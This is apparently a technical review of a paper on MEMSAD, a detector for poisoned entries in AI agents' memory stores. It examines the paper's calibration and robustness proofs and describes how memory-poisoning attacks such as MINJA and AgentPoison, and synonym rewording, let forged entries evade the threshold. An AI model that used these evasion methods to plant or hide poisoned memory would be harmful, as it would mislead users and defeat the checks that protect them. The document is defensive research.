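The main experiments used 50 reference entries, which require a gap of 0.13. But Gowda quotes a margin of 0.08 when checking the lemma against reworded MINJA entries. No sample size gives 0.08 with this spread, because 2σ alone is about 0.086. A spread of about 0.027 would give 0.08, but then the bound at N = 50 would also be about 0.027 instead of 0.044.

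This may explain why 80% of those entries evaded detection despite a reported gap of 0.13. If the required gap is also about 0.13, most of the entries may have had gaps just below it.

The repaired lemma needs no allowance for calibration error, but that error still affects the false positive rate and limits how well a defender can predict the threshold before collecting the reference set.

### The missing assumption in Theorem 11

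The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that scores be independent and lie in a known range. For scores between −1 and 1, the inequality is

P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−Nt²/2).

Setting the right-hand side to δ/2 = 0.025 with N = 50 gives t = √(2 ln 80 / 50) = 0.42. An error of up to 0.42 in the mean would make the threshold useless, because the threshold in Gowda's smaller test store was only 0.473.

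The proof then multiplies this result by σ, the spread of the scores, which reduces it from 0.42 to 0.018. Gowda explains the extra factor as a constant that absorbs the length of the range, but σ isn't such a constant and doesn't appear in Hoeffding's inequality. A defender would need about 27,000 clean entries to reach 0.018 with Hoeffding's inequality.

The smaller figure is correct if the scores are Gaussian or have tails that thin out as fast as a Gaussian's. Without that assumption, Theorem 11 is false. Suppose 99% of clean entries score 0.35, and the other 1%, which closely repeat users' questions, score 0.75. The true mean is 0.354 and the true spread is 0.040, so τ* is 0.434. A sample of 50 contains none of the high-scoring entries 60% of the time. The measured spread is then zero and the measured threshold is 0.35, which is 0.084 too low. Under Theorem 11, the error should exceed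 0.040 at most 5% of the time.

Real scores are less extreme, but they may not be Gaussian, because half of the deployed score is a maximum over queries and Gowda's store mixes seven kinds of entry, from calendar events to configuration settings. For Gaussian scores with a spread of 0.043, the threshold's standard error at N = 50 would be about 0.011. The observed error is 0.027, about two and a half times as large, and the ratio is similar at every sample size in the table. Either the observed figures come from unusually bad samples or the scores have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

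The false positive rate also departs from the Gaussian prediction, but in the other direction. About 2.3% of a Gaussian distribution lies more than two standard deviations above its mean, so a test on 1,000 clean entries should produce about 23 false alarms, but Gowda reports none.

A footnote in the proof suggests replacing Hoeffding's inequality with an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the measured variance. The standard form of that bound has a second term that depends on the range and shrinks as 1/N. At N = 50 this term alone is nearly 0.5, so the substitution would not justify the published figures.

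### Errors that remain with unlimited calibration data

Even a perfectly measured threshold makes mistakes if clean and poisoned scores overlap. Theorem 10 describes the overlap with two Gaussian distributions that have the same spread. Their separation is

ρ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ,

where μ₀ is the mean clean score and μ₁ the mean poisoned score. If clean and poisoned entries are equally common, the best threshold lies halfway between the means, and the error rate there is Φ(−ρ/2). Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below x. No number of clean entries reduces this error.

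In this model, the separation is ρ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC). Gowda measured an AUROC of 0.914 for MINJA and 0.816 for InjecMEM, an attack that plants its entries in a single interaction. The separations are therefore 1.93 and 1.27 spreads. MEMSAD's threshold at κ = 2 is two spreads above the clean mean, so the share of poisoned entries above it should be Φ(ρ − 2).

| Attack | AUROC | Separation | Lowest possible error | Predicted detection at κ = 2 | Measured detection |
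|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 0.914 | 1.93 | 17% | 47% | 40% |
| InjecMEM | 0.816 | 1.27 | 26% | 23% | 20% |
| AgentPoison, ordinary queries | 0.870 | 1.59 | 21% | 34% | 0% |

The first two predictions are close to the measured rates, but the samples are too small to give the model much support. The measured rates are 4 of 10 MINJA entries and 3 of 15 InjecMEM entries, with 95% confidence intervals of 12% to 74% and 4% to 48%. In another test with the same encoder and κ, but only five poisoned entries per attack, MEMSAD caught 80% of the MINJA entries and 40% of the InjecMEM entries.

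Calibration error adds to the uncertainty. Under the Gaussian model, moving the threshold up by the observed 0.027 lowers MINJA's predicted detection rate to 24%, and moving it down by the same amount raises the rate to 71%.

AgentPoison shows how a detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still catch no poisoned entries. The model assumes that poisoned scores are as spread out as clean ones, but AgentPoison's entries share a trigger and may all score about the same. If every poisoned entry scores higher than 87% of clean entries and lower than the rest, the AUROC is 0.87, but a threshold that only 2% of clean entries exceed catches none of the poisoned ones.

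Gowda also uses Theorem 10 to argue that MEMSAD needs close to the smallest possible number of clean entries. Gowda treats the extra error as proportional to the distance between the measured threshold and the best one, but the extra error grows with the square of that distance, because a small upward move from the best threshold prevents as many false alarms as it adds misses. For MINJA, a threshold 0.1 spreads away from the best one adds about 0.12 percentage points of error, whereas Gowda's formula gives 1.25.

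The other gap is that the proof is about the halfway point, while MEMSAD uses a different threshold. For MINJA, the halfway point is 0.97 standard deviations above the clean mean, and MEMSAD's threshold is 2 standard deviations above it. More clean entries bring the measured threshold closer to μ₀ + 2σ, not to the halfway point. The higher threshold is sensible when clean entries far outnumber poisoned ones, but the proof doesn't show that MEMSAD calibrates efficiently.

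The paper's table of required sample sizes reflects this confusion. For MINJA, it implies that about three clean entries are enough to bring the sum of the false positive and miss rates to 5% or less. By Theorem 10's formula, that sum can't fall below 2 × 17% ≈ 33% for MINJA, however many clean entries are used. A sum of 5% requires a separation of at least 3.9 spreads.

Lowering κ catches more poisoned entries but also flags more clean ones. In a store of 200 entries, reducing κ from 2 to 1 raised InjecMEM detection from 40% to 80% and the false positive rate from 0% to 10%.

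### Calibrating with the right queries

Each score depends on both the entry and the query history. In Gowda's tests, the choice of queries had a larger effect than the number of reference entries.

MEMSAD missed every AgentPoison entry when the history contained ordinary queries (plain calibration) and caught every one when it contained triggered queries (triggered calibration). Triggered calibration also raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 1.000. The clean entries were slightly less similar to the triggered queries than to the ordinary ones, so the threshold in the smaller store fell from 0.473 to 0.436. With plain calibration, MEMSAD caught no AgentPoison entries at any κ between 1 and 3.

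The perfect detection rate therefore applies to an attack whose key the defender already has. A rolling history would pick up triggered queries only once someone starts using the attack, and the defender would then have to rescan everything already stored.

Unrepresentative queries cause the opposite failure. Gowda set the threshold with four kinds of query and measured how many clean entries exceeded it:

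| Queries used for calibration | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| From the same domain | 9.0% and 13.8% |
| Half from the same domain | 37.0% |
| Random | 95.4% |
| From another domain | 97.4% |

The two figures in the first row come from the AgentPoison and MINJA tests. The shape of the score distribution can't explain rates above 95%, because in any distribution at most 1/(1 + κ²) of the values lie more than κ standard deviations above the mean, which is 20% for κ = 2. The threshold must therefore have come from scores against one set of queries, while the detector scored new entries against a different set.

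A simple precaution, then, is to rescore the reference entries whenever the history changes. With 50 entries and 20 queries, this takes 1,000 dot products. The AUROC for MINJA and InjecMEM stayed the same in all four conditions, so the detector ranked these entries equally well in each, and only the threshold was wrong.

The first row is harder to explain. As in the main test, the queries came from the right domain, κ was 2 and the store held 1,000 entries, yet the false positive rate was 9% or more instead of 0.00. Since the conditions were apparently similar, it isn't safe to assume that a new deployment will also have a rate of zero.

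Queries also change over time. Theorem 12 concerns a rolling window of m steps during which clean scores drift by Δ per step. A short window gives a noisy estimate, with an error of about σ/√m, while a long one includes outdated data, with an error of about mΔ. The two balance at

m = (σ/Δ)^(2/3),

and the total error is then proportional to σ^(2/3)Δ^(1/3). With σ = 0.043 and a drift of 0.0001 per step, and ignoring constants, the best window is about 57 steps and the total error about 0.011. If the drift is ten times faster, the best window shrinks to 12 steps and the error grows to about 0.025.

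The calculation works if m is the size of a window of clean reference entries, but Gowda defines m as the capacity of the query history. The proof takes the σ/√m term from Theorem 11, where the sample consists of clean entries, and adding queries to the history doesn't add clean entries to that sample. The theorem also assumes gradual drift, so it doesn't cover a user who changes jobs and starts asking about something new.

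### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration limits false alarms without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Instead of a mean and a spread, it uses ranks. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied it to phishing detectors, and the same method works with any fixed score, including MEMSAD's. For n clean documents with scores s₁, …, sₙ, a new document x with score s(x) gets the p-value

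p(x) = (1 + number of clean documents with sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the highest false positive rate the defender will accept.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that if x is clean, every ordering of the n + 1 clean documents is equally likely. The score of x is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. Without ties, p(x) ≤ α only if the score is among the top α(n + 1), which has probability at most α. Ties can only raise the p-value, so the bound still holds.

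This argument does not involve poisoned documents, and Bista and colleagues state that they do not guarantee recall, their term for the true positive rate.

The number of clean documents, n, limits how small α can be. The p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so with 50 clean documents the smallest usable α is 1/51, or just under 2%. If a defender sets α to 1% with that sample, the detector never flags anything. An α of 1% needs at least 99 clean documents, and 0.1% needs 999. The OpenAI example has only three, so the Cook entry gets a p-value of 1/4 even though it scores above all of them.

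The bound also holds only on average over calibration samples. At the 1/51 setting, the detector flags anything that scores above all 50 clean documents. Its false positive rate exceeds 5% whenever none of the 50 scores in the top 5% of clean documents, which has probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Bista and colleagues measured this variation with a fine-tuned BERT model and a 1% target. With 100 calibration emails, the false positive rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some samples exceeded the target. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

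Enforcing the bound can greatly reduce detection. In the same study, GPT-4o rated emails for phishing but used only ten distinct values, which left few places to put a threshold. A threshold tuned on validation data caught 88.7% of malicious emails with a false positive rate of 1.5%. The conformal threshold for a 1% target cut false positives to 0.1% and detection to 56.4%. Bista and colleagues say they would reject this scorer at that target. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o gave 105 distinct scores and raised detection to 73.2%.

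Because α is an average over clean documents, one group can still receive most of the false alarms. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem in detecting machine-written text. Longer texts tended to get higher scores, and a single conformal threshold let most machine-written texts through. Zhu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, which bounded the false positive rate within each range and improved detection. Separate thresholds require more data, and they drew 5,000 human-written texts from each dataset. If a defender divided 50 reference entries among the seven categories in Gowda's store, each category would get about seven, and the lowest false positive rate the defender could enforce per category would be 1/8.

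### When clean documents are not exchangeable

Exchangeability fails if new clean documents differ systematically from the calibration set. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on those from SpamAssassin, the false positive rate was 2.1% against a target of 1%. If the two distributions differ by ε in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event), the bound weakens to α + ε. For a store that adds documents on new subjects, ε is unknown and may be large.

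*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding poisoned images in training data, shows a much larger failure. It adds random noise to each image and flags the image if the model's output barely changes, since a planted trigger tends to hold the output steady. The stated bound on the false positive rate is α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean calibration images. With n = 100 and α = 5%, the bound is about 6%, but the measured rate reached 31.2% on one dataset and 29.6% on another.

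Chance can't explain this, because with 100 calibration images the false positive rate should vary between samples by only about 2 percentage points. A more likely cause is that the model had trained on the images under inspection, while the calibration images were a separate set. A model often responds more steadily to images it has trained on, and this detector treats steadiness as a sign of poison. The same mistake with documents would be to tune an encoder on the store and then calibrate on documents from elsewhere.

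Poison in the reference set breaks the assumption too. With 50 reference entries at the 1/51 setting, the threshold is the highest score among them, so a single unnoticed poisoned entry can raise it. The risk grows if the defender refreshes the reference set from the store, because the store contains any poisoned entries the detector has missed.

### A bound on misses needs examples of attacks

If the reference set consists of poisoned examples instead of clean ones, the same conformal proof bounds the share of poisoned items that the detector accepts as clean. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for image–caption pairs used to train vision models. An attacker adds a visual trigger to some images and gives them captions that name a target, such as a banana.

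The detector CASCADE first collects the 100 pairs whose captions match their images worst and treats them as the poisoned reference set. It then compares each remaining uncertain caption with the reference captions, and accepts the pair as clean if its caption differs from them more than nearly all of them differ from one another. With ε = 5%, CASCADE should wrongly accept at most 5% of the poisoned pairs it tests this way.

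This holds only if new poisoned pairs are exchangeable with the reference pairs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their selection satisfies this only approximately, since the reference set contains the most blatant mismatches. An attacker can also craft pairs that differ more from the reference set. When Chen and colleagues optimised the trigger against the detector and replaced the template captions with varied descriptions of the target, the average AUROC fell from 0.987 to 0.939, and the false positive rate needed to catch every poisoned pair rose from 5.8% to 11.4%. Detection remained good, but these figures don't measure whether the miss rate stayed below ε.

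For MEMSAD, a 5% limit on misses would require at least 19 poisoned entries that resemble future attacks. Under the Gaussian model, a threshold set to catch 95% of MINJA entries would lie only 0.29 standard deviations above the clean mean, so the detector would reject 39% of clean entries. If the next attack were InjecMEM instead, the detector would miss 16% of its entries, three times the intended rate, because they score lower. Exchangeability is a reasonable approximation for false alarms if clean documents keep arriving from roughly the same sources. It is much less reasonable for misses, because an attacker chooses the next poisoned entry after seeing what earlier ones achieved.

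Gowda recognises this difference. A distribution-free result in the appendix limits how far the false positive rate can stray from its target, and the appendix explains that no such result follows for the detection rate, because the calibration set contains no poisoned entries. For new attacks, Gowda instead assumes that their scores are close to those of a known attack. Closeness here means the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one set of scores has to move to match the other. If the distance is d and the scores are Gaussian, the detection rate changes by at most

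√(d / (1.25σ)),

apart from calibration error. MINJA and InjecMEM scores are 0.66 spreads apart in the Gaussian model, so the formula allows a change of 72 percentage points. Starting from MINJA's predicted 47%, that guarantees nothing about InjecMEM. Even a distance of one hundredth of a spread allows a change of 9 points.

A defender can avoid collecting attack examples by restricting which attacks the guarantee covers. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) compares a training set known to be clean with a possibly poisoned version of it. For a given input, each version yields a set of labels that are plausible at a chosen confidence level. An attack counts as effective only if the poisoned version's set contains just the attacker's label and the clean version's set excludes it. The test therefore checks whether the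 two sets share no labels.

The guarantee therefore follows almost directly from the definition, much as MEMSAD's flag depends on a large enough similarity gap. It also requires a trusted clean copy of the data. A company with an audited snapshot of its document store might have one, but an agent that has collected notes from emails and web pages usually does not.

### False alarms in a large store

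Gowda found no false alarms among 1,000 clean entries at κ = 2, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.004 for the false positive rate. At the upper end, a store of a million clean documents would produce 0.004 × 1,000,000 = 4,000 false alarms. The other rates in this section give larger numbers:

| False positive rate | Basis | False alarms per million clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Upper limit from Gowda's main test | 4,000 |
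| 1.96% | Lowest conformal rate with 50 clean documents | 19,600 |
| 2.3% | Gaussian scores at κ = 2 | 22,800 |
| 9.6% | Gowda's distribution-free limit with 200 clean entries | 96,000 |
| 9.0–13.8% | Gowda's test with queries from the same domain | 90,000–138,000 |

For a personal assistant with 1,000 memory entries, a false-positive rate of 0.4% means four wrongly rejected notes. In the larger store, suppose 100 documents are poisoned and the detector catches 40% of them, the rate MEMSAD achieved for MINJA. The defender then has 4,040 flags to review, of which 40 are correct. At one minute per document, the review takes about 67 hours and still leaves 60 poisoned documents in the store.

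A more useful target might be 100 false alarms per million clean documents. A defender would have to test about 30,000 clean documents without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector meets this target. Enforcing it by conformal calibration would require a reference set of at least 9,999 clean documents.

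## What must hold of the encoder, and what rewording does to the guarantee

MEMSAD's lemma and threshold both concern embeddings, but an attacker submits text. After a rejection, the attacker can reword the entry and try again, and how far that moves the embedding depends on the encoder. Gowda makes one formal assumption about the encoder, and it does not limit how far rewording can move the embedding.

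### The encoder assumption

Assumption 5, "encoder regularity", has three parts:

1. No text has the zero vector as its embedding.
2. The encoder satisfies differentiability with respect to the embedding itself, so the scores change smoothly as the embedding moves.
3. Every embedding has length 1.

The first part is needed because cosine similarity divides by length. Any encoder that meets it can also meet the third by dividing each vector by its length. The second always holds, because the cosine between a unit vector and a fixed query is a smooth function of that vector, however that vector was produced.

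An encoder that gave every distinct text a random direction in 384 dimensions would satisfy all three. If the attacker changed "led" to "run" in "Tim Cook has led OpenAI since 2024", the new embedding would be unrelated to the old one, and its similarity to the query would typically be within about 0.05 of zero. This encoder would be useless for retrieval, but MEMSAD's theorems would apply to it as much as to a real one. The theorems are about points on a sphere, so they can't show how rewording a text moves its embedding.

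### A Lipschitz condition

The usual way to limit such movement is a Lipschitz condition. In Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, a function is K-Lipschitz if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most K times that distance. For an encoder, with d(c, c′) as the distance between two texts, this would be

‖E(c) − E(c′)‖ ≤ L · d(c, c′).

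Because a query's embedding has length 1, the text's similarity to any query then also changes by at most L · d(c, c′). The forged Cook entry has a maximum-only score of 0.90, which is 0.08 above the threshold of 0.82. If each swapped word moved the embedding by at most 0.01, swapping all seven words would lower the score by at most 0.07, and MEMSAD would still flag the entry. That would be a guarantee about rewording, but only for rewordings of an entry that the detector already catches, and an attacker can also write a different text from scratch.

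The size of L matters because every encoder, including the random one, satisfies the condition with L = 2. Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, and two different texts differ by at least one edit.

Text also needs a suitable distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, recommends the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses it to certify convolutional text classifiers. On a news dataset, the method could verify 38.80% of classifications as correct and stable against any one-character edit, and 13.93% against any two such edits. Changing "led" to its synonym "run" takes three edits, so even the two-edit certificate doesn't cover it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), another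 review, describes this work as a first step for language.

### What is known about transformers

MEMSAD's default encoder is a transformer, and a transformer's Lipschitz constant is harder to bound than a convolutional network's. A transformer's main component, self-attention, replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, and the weights depend on those vectors. Kim and colleagues proved that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if inputs can be arbitrarily large.

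The proof uses a token whose vector is zero. That token gives every other token equal weight, and moving it slightly shifts weight towards some of them. Its output is a weighted average of the tokens, so the further apart the others are, the faster the output changes. With three one-dimensional tokens at 0, 10 and −10, and the attention parameter set to 1, the output for the first token changes about 67 times as fast as the token itself. With the outer tokens at 100 and −100, the factor is about 6,667.

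Real transformers rescale the vectors before or after each attention layer, which keeps them within a bounded region. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that, within such a region, the Lipschitz constant of one layer grows at most like √n for n tokens. On ordinary text in BERT, they measured growth closer to n^(1/4), so a text 16 times as long was roughly twice as sensitive. A certificate also has to allow for inputs built to be sensitive, where they found that growth followed √n, which would make a text 16 times as long four times as sensitive.

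*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) uses the actual attention weights to derive a bound that is tighter for many practical inputs. The bound is smaller when a token attends almost entirely to one other token. But it was tested on vision models. It is also local, valid near one particular input, and swapping a word replaces one token vector with another that may be far away.

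Bounds for single layers also multiply, so twelve layers with a constant of 10 each give 10¹² for the whole stack. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues trained language models while limiting the overall bound. Their 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to raise the bound to 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far smaller, since the activations they observed were far from the worst case. But as a certificate for unit-length embeddings, 10²⁶⁴ is worse than the trivial bound of 2, the largest possible distance between two such embeddings.

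### Small changes that reverse the meaning

A very smooth encoder would create a different problem, because some small edits change the meaning a great deal. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grant funding. Changing "may" to "may very well" produced a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating one of the sentences produced 0.98, so the contradictory pair scored as more similar than the pair that agreed.

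Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, tried to correct this weakness in four encoders by adding training examples in which a small edit changes the meaning, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The encoders got better at separating some of these pairs, particularly negations, but worse at retrieval in general. A standard ranking score fell by 8–9% for the three smaller encoders and by 40% for the largest. One of the smaller encoders was MiniLM-L6, which has the same design as MEMSAD's default encoder.

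A detector that uses only embeddings also has this limitation, so a single changed name or an added "not" can be as hard to catch as the changed digits in the supplier's bank details.

### Gradient coupling

Gowda's main theoretical result, the gradient coupling theorem (Theorem 7), concerns attackers who can move the embedding directly. Let R(e) be the similarity between an embedding e and the closest query in the history. The theorem applies to any detector whose score D is an increasing function of R, D = g(R). By the chain rule,

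∇D = g′(R) · ∇R.

The gradient of a function points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. Since g′(R) is positive, the gradients of the detection score and of the similarity to that query point the same way, so any small move of the embedding that lowers the score also lowers the similarity.

In a two-dimensional example, the query is at (1, 0) and the Cook entry is at (0.90, 0.44). On the unit circle, the gradient of R is the query minus R times the entry. This equals (0.19, −0.39) and has length 0.44, so a step of 0.01 directly away from the query lowers the similarity by about 0.0044. For the maximum-only detector, g changes nothing and D equals R, so the detection score falls by the same amount.

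For that detector the theorem is close to a tautology, because the two quantities are the same number. It also doesn't need calculus, because if D increases with R, a lower D always means a lower R, whether the embedding moved gradually or jumped.

The query in R may also differ from the victim query. Suppose the history contains only a paraphrase of the victim query, 20° away from it, and the poisoned entry lies halfway between them, 10° from each. If the entry moves 5° towards the victim query, its similarity to the paraphrase falls from 0.985 to 0.966, while its similarity to the victim query rises from 0.985 to 0.996. The detection score therefore falls while retrieval for the victim query improves. This is consistent with the theorem, because R refers to the paraphrase.

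### The converse and the deployed score

The second part of Theorem 7 is a converse. If D does not increase consistently with R, there are two embeddings where the second has a higher similarity but a lower detection score than the first. Because the embeddings lie on a sphere, a continuous path connects them. Gowda sets the retrieval and detection thresholds to the first embedding's values, so the second embedding's similarity is above the retrieval threshold and its detection score is below the detection threshold.

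The converse shows that evasion is possible at some pair of thresholds, but these are chosen to suit the proof and may not be the pair in use. For example, a detector whose score dips slightly between similarities of 0.30 and 0.31 fails the condition, but the dip doesn't help an attacker if the detector's actual threshold is 0.82.

For MEMSAD's deployed half-and-half score, however, the problem does arise at the actual threshold. Suppose a poisoned entry in the OpenAI example has similarities of 0.85, 0.35 and 0.30 to the three queries. It would rank first for the victim query, ahead of the Altman document at 0.80, and the maximum-only detector would flag it. But its average similarity is 0.50, so its half-and-half score is 0.675. That is below the threshold of 0.71, so the deployed detector accepts it.

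Gowda acknowledges that the coupling is weaker for this score and offers Corollary 17 instead. It assumes that the gradients of the average and the maximum don't oppose each other too strongly:

⟨∇s_mean, ∇s_max⟩ ≥ −β‖∇s_max‖², with β < 1 when each part counts for half.

Gowda measured β for six encoders and found values of at most 0.4. Under this assumption, by the corollary, every small move that lowers the combined score also lowers the maximum.

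The proof shows only that the gradients of the combined score and the maximum form an acute angle, so a small move can still raise one and lower the other. For example, if ∇s_max is (1, 0) and ∇s_mean is (0, 1), the assumption holds with β = 0. A small move in the direction (1, −2) then raises the maximum by one unit and changes the combined score by ½ − 1 = −½ unit. The corollary's conclusion would hold for every move only if the gradient of the combined score pointed in the same direction as the gradient of the maximum.

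Such a move might change the Cook entry's similarities from 0.90, 0.45 and 0.60 to 0.91, 0.40 and 0.55. The entry would then be closer to the victim query, but its combined score would fall from 0.775 to 0.765.

### The range between retrieval and detection

The theorem establishes that any continuous change that reduces the risk of detection also lowers the entry's similarity. According to the paper's abstract, such a change also worsens the entry's retrieval rank, but an entry can lose similarity without losing rank. When the Cook entry's similarity falls from 0.90 to 0.82, its maximum-only score falls too, as the theorem requires. MEMSAD no longer flags the entry at 0.82, yet the entry still ranks first because the Altman document's similarity is only 0.80.

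Gowda also measures how far a document's score must move to evade detection, dividing its excess over the threshold by the spread of clean scores. For the Cook entry this is 0.08/0.02, or four spreads. The attacker covers this seemingly large distance without the entry losing any places in the ranking.

With k = 2, as calculated earlier, the range for retrieval without a flag runs from 0.70 to 0.82. The obvious response is to lower the threshold. The table shows what that does in the OpenAI example, where the clean documents' maximum-only scores are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76:

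| Threshold | Similarities at which poison is retrieved and can pass | Clean documents above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | above 0.70, up to 0.82 | none |
| 0.79 | above 0.70, up to 0.79 | Altman |
| 0.77 | above 0.70, up to 0.77 | Altman, ChatGPT |
| 0.75 | above 0.70, up to 0.75 | all three |
| 0.70 | none | all three |

From 0.75 onward, before the range closes, the detector rejects every clean document in the store. No threshold can keep a clean document and remove a poisoned one with the same score. Retrieving more documents widens the range. With k = 3, a poisoned document only needs to score higher than the Apple document, which scores 0.60.

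A guarantee could instead be about rank. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) certifies a query if no word substitution can lift a lower-ranked document into the top K. For a BERT ranking model on one passage dataset, the method certified 15.0% of queries at K = 5. Coverage generally shrinks as K grows, but at K = 4 the method certified only 7.5%, because the fifth document could often be moved up one place. The certificate covers only rewordings of documents already in the ranking, and a poisoned document is usually a new one.

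### Synonyms

Proposition 13 covers attackers who swap words for synonyms. If each swap moves the embedding by at most ε, then r swaps change both the similarity to any query and the detection score by at most rε. The proof adds up the r movements and uses the query embedding's length of 1. The proposition amounts to a Lipschitz condition, with the number of swaps as the distance.

Gowda tested an attacker who knew the threshold and replaced words from a list of more than 60 synonym pairs, keeping each entry in the top k. The share of queries for which poison was retrieved did not change:

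| Attack | Entries that evaded detection | Average swaps per entry | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 4.2 | −0.01 |
| MINJA | 80% | 3.8 | −0.02 |
| InjecMEM | 100% | 5.1 | −0.01 |

With ε = 0.004, the bound for InjecMEM is 5.1 × 0.004 = 0.020, which matches the table. For MINJA it is 0.015, slightly less than the reported change, possibly because of rounding.

Gowda's explanation is that synonyms make discrete jumps, which escape the coupling between detection and retrieval. But the detector uses the embedding, so the bound limits the detection score as tightly as the similarity. If neither can change by more than 0.02, an entry can evade detection only if its score was already within 0.02 of the threshold. The Cook entry is 0.08 above the threshold and would need at least 20 swaps that each change the score by 0.004, but it has only seven words.

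Gowda's ε of 0.004 looks too small. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.96, like the "may very well" pair, are √(2 − 2 × 0.96) = 0.28 apart, or 0.14 for each of the two added words. That pair comes from a different encoder and isn't a synonym swap, but 0.14 is 35 times Gowda's figure, which looks more like a typical change in similarity per swap than a limit on how far the embedding moves. With ε = 0.14, five swaps could change a similarity by up to 0.7, so the proposition would still be true but explain very little.

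### What the synonym tests measured

The high evasion rates may mostly reflect entries that MEMSAD already missed before rewording. In the main test, with ordinary queries, 100% of the AgentPoison entries, 60% of the MINJA entries and 80% of the InjecMEM entries evaded detection with their original wording. Gowda doesn't specify whether the synonym test used the same entries and calibration. If it did, rewording raised the MINJA rate to 80% (two more entries out of 10) and the InjecMEM rate to 100% (three more out of 15), while the AgentPoison rate stayed at 100%.

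The Gaussian model from the calibration analysis predicts an effect of about this size. Lowering MINJA's scores by 0.02, roughly half the spread of clean scores, reduces the predicted detection rate from 47% to 30%. For InjecMEM, a drop of 0.01 reduces it from 23% to 17%.

A second set of results, from the appendix, looks quite different:

| Attack | Caught before rewording | Caught after rewording | Caught after rewording, by the first test |
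|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MINJA | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| InjecMEM | 20% | 0% | 0% |

For AgentPoison, the appendix used triggered calibration, in which the query history already contains the attacker's trigger. The 100% evasion in the first test is what one would expect from ordinary queries. Under triggered calibration, the entries' similarity to the queries is about 0.78, against a threshold of about 0.43, so a change of 0.01 or 0.02 does not affect detection. This result supports the bound and contradicts the idea that synonyms generally evade detection.

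The two MINJA results are harder to reconcile: 80% of the reworded entries escape detection in one, while MEMSAD catches 80% in the other. Gowda's tests differ in the number of poisoned entries and in calibration, and either could explain the discrepancy.

A third test used 60 poisoned passages per condition. MEMSAD caught all the passages, both in their original form and after a program had optimised them for retrieval, but synonym swaps pushed most of them below the threshold. Either most of the passages originally scored within 0.02 of the threshold, or the swaps changed their scores by much more than the 0.02 seen in the first test.

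"No loss of retrieval" is also a less informative result for MINJA and InjecMEM, because their poison was rarely retrieved in the first place. In the main test with 1,000 entries, MINJA's poison reached the top five for 14% of victim queries and InjecMEM's for 7%. AgentPoison's unchanged rate is more informative because the attack succeeded on every query containing its trigger.

### Why the hardness result doesn't protect the defender

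Gowda also proves that optimal evasion is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. The problem is to decide whether some text within r edits of a given one is similar enough to the query to be retrieved but still below the detection threshold. The proof relates this to finding the closest point in a lattice, which is known to be hard. It uses an encoder built for the purpose, which sums one vector per word. Gowda lists the restriction to piecewise-linear encoders of this kind as a limitation.

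Such a result concerns the worst case. An attacker needs only one rewording that passes, not the fewest possible edits or a method that works on every text. It may also be easy to try every version of a short text. If five words can each be kept or swapped for one of two replacements, there are only 3⁵ = 243 versions.

On longer texts, a greedy search, which makes the best available single change at each step, can still do well. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that for some text classifiers, under simplifying assumptions, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible effect. If the same held for a detection score that the best rewording could lower by 0.020, greedy search would lower it by at least 0.0126.

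The 63% result requires diminishing returns, meaning that each change helps the attacker less when other changes have already been made. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) gives an example in which this fails for BERT, so the 63% isn't guaranteed there. Greedy attacks can still succeed without that guarantee. Gowda's own synonym attacker was greedy, and it got 80–100% of the entries through. RAGSentinel tries to make the search harder by hiding its surrogate encoder from the attacker.

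### Adding character statistics

MEMSAD+, Gowda's partial repair, adds a second score to the embedding score by comparing the frequencies of short runs of characters in each entry with those in clean entries. It flags an entry if either score exceeds its threshold. The second score can help because synonyms with similar embeddings are often spelled very differently. For example, "boss" contains the pairs bo, os and ss, and "chief" contains none of these.

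In the appendix test, the added check raised detection of InjecMEM's original entries from 20% to 60% and of its reworded entries from 0% to 40%. Results for the other two attacks didn't change, and one in five reworded MINJA entries still went undetected. InjecMEM builds its entries from eight templates, so the character statistics may have picked up repeated phrasing.

Gowda reports no false positive rates alongside these results. Since MEMSAD+ flags anything that either check flags, its false positive rate can't be lower than the embedding check's at the same threshold.

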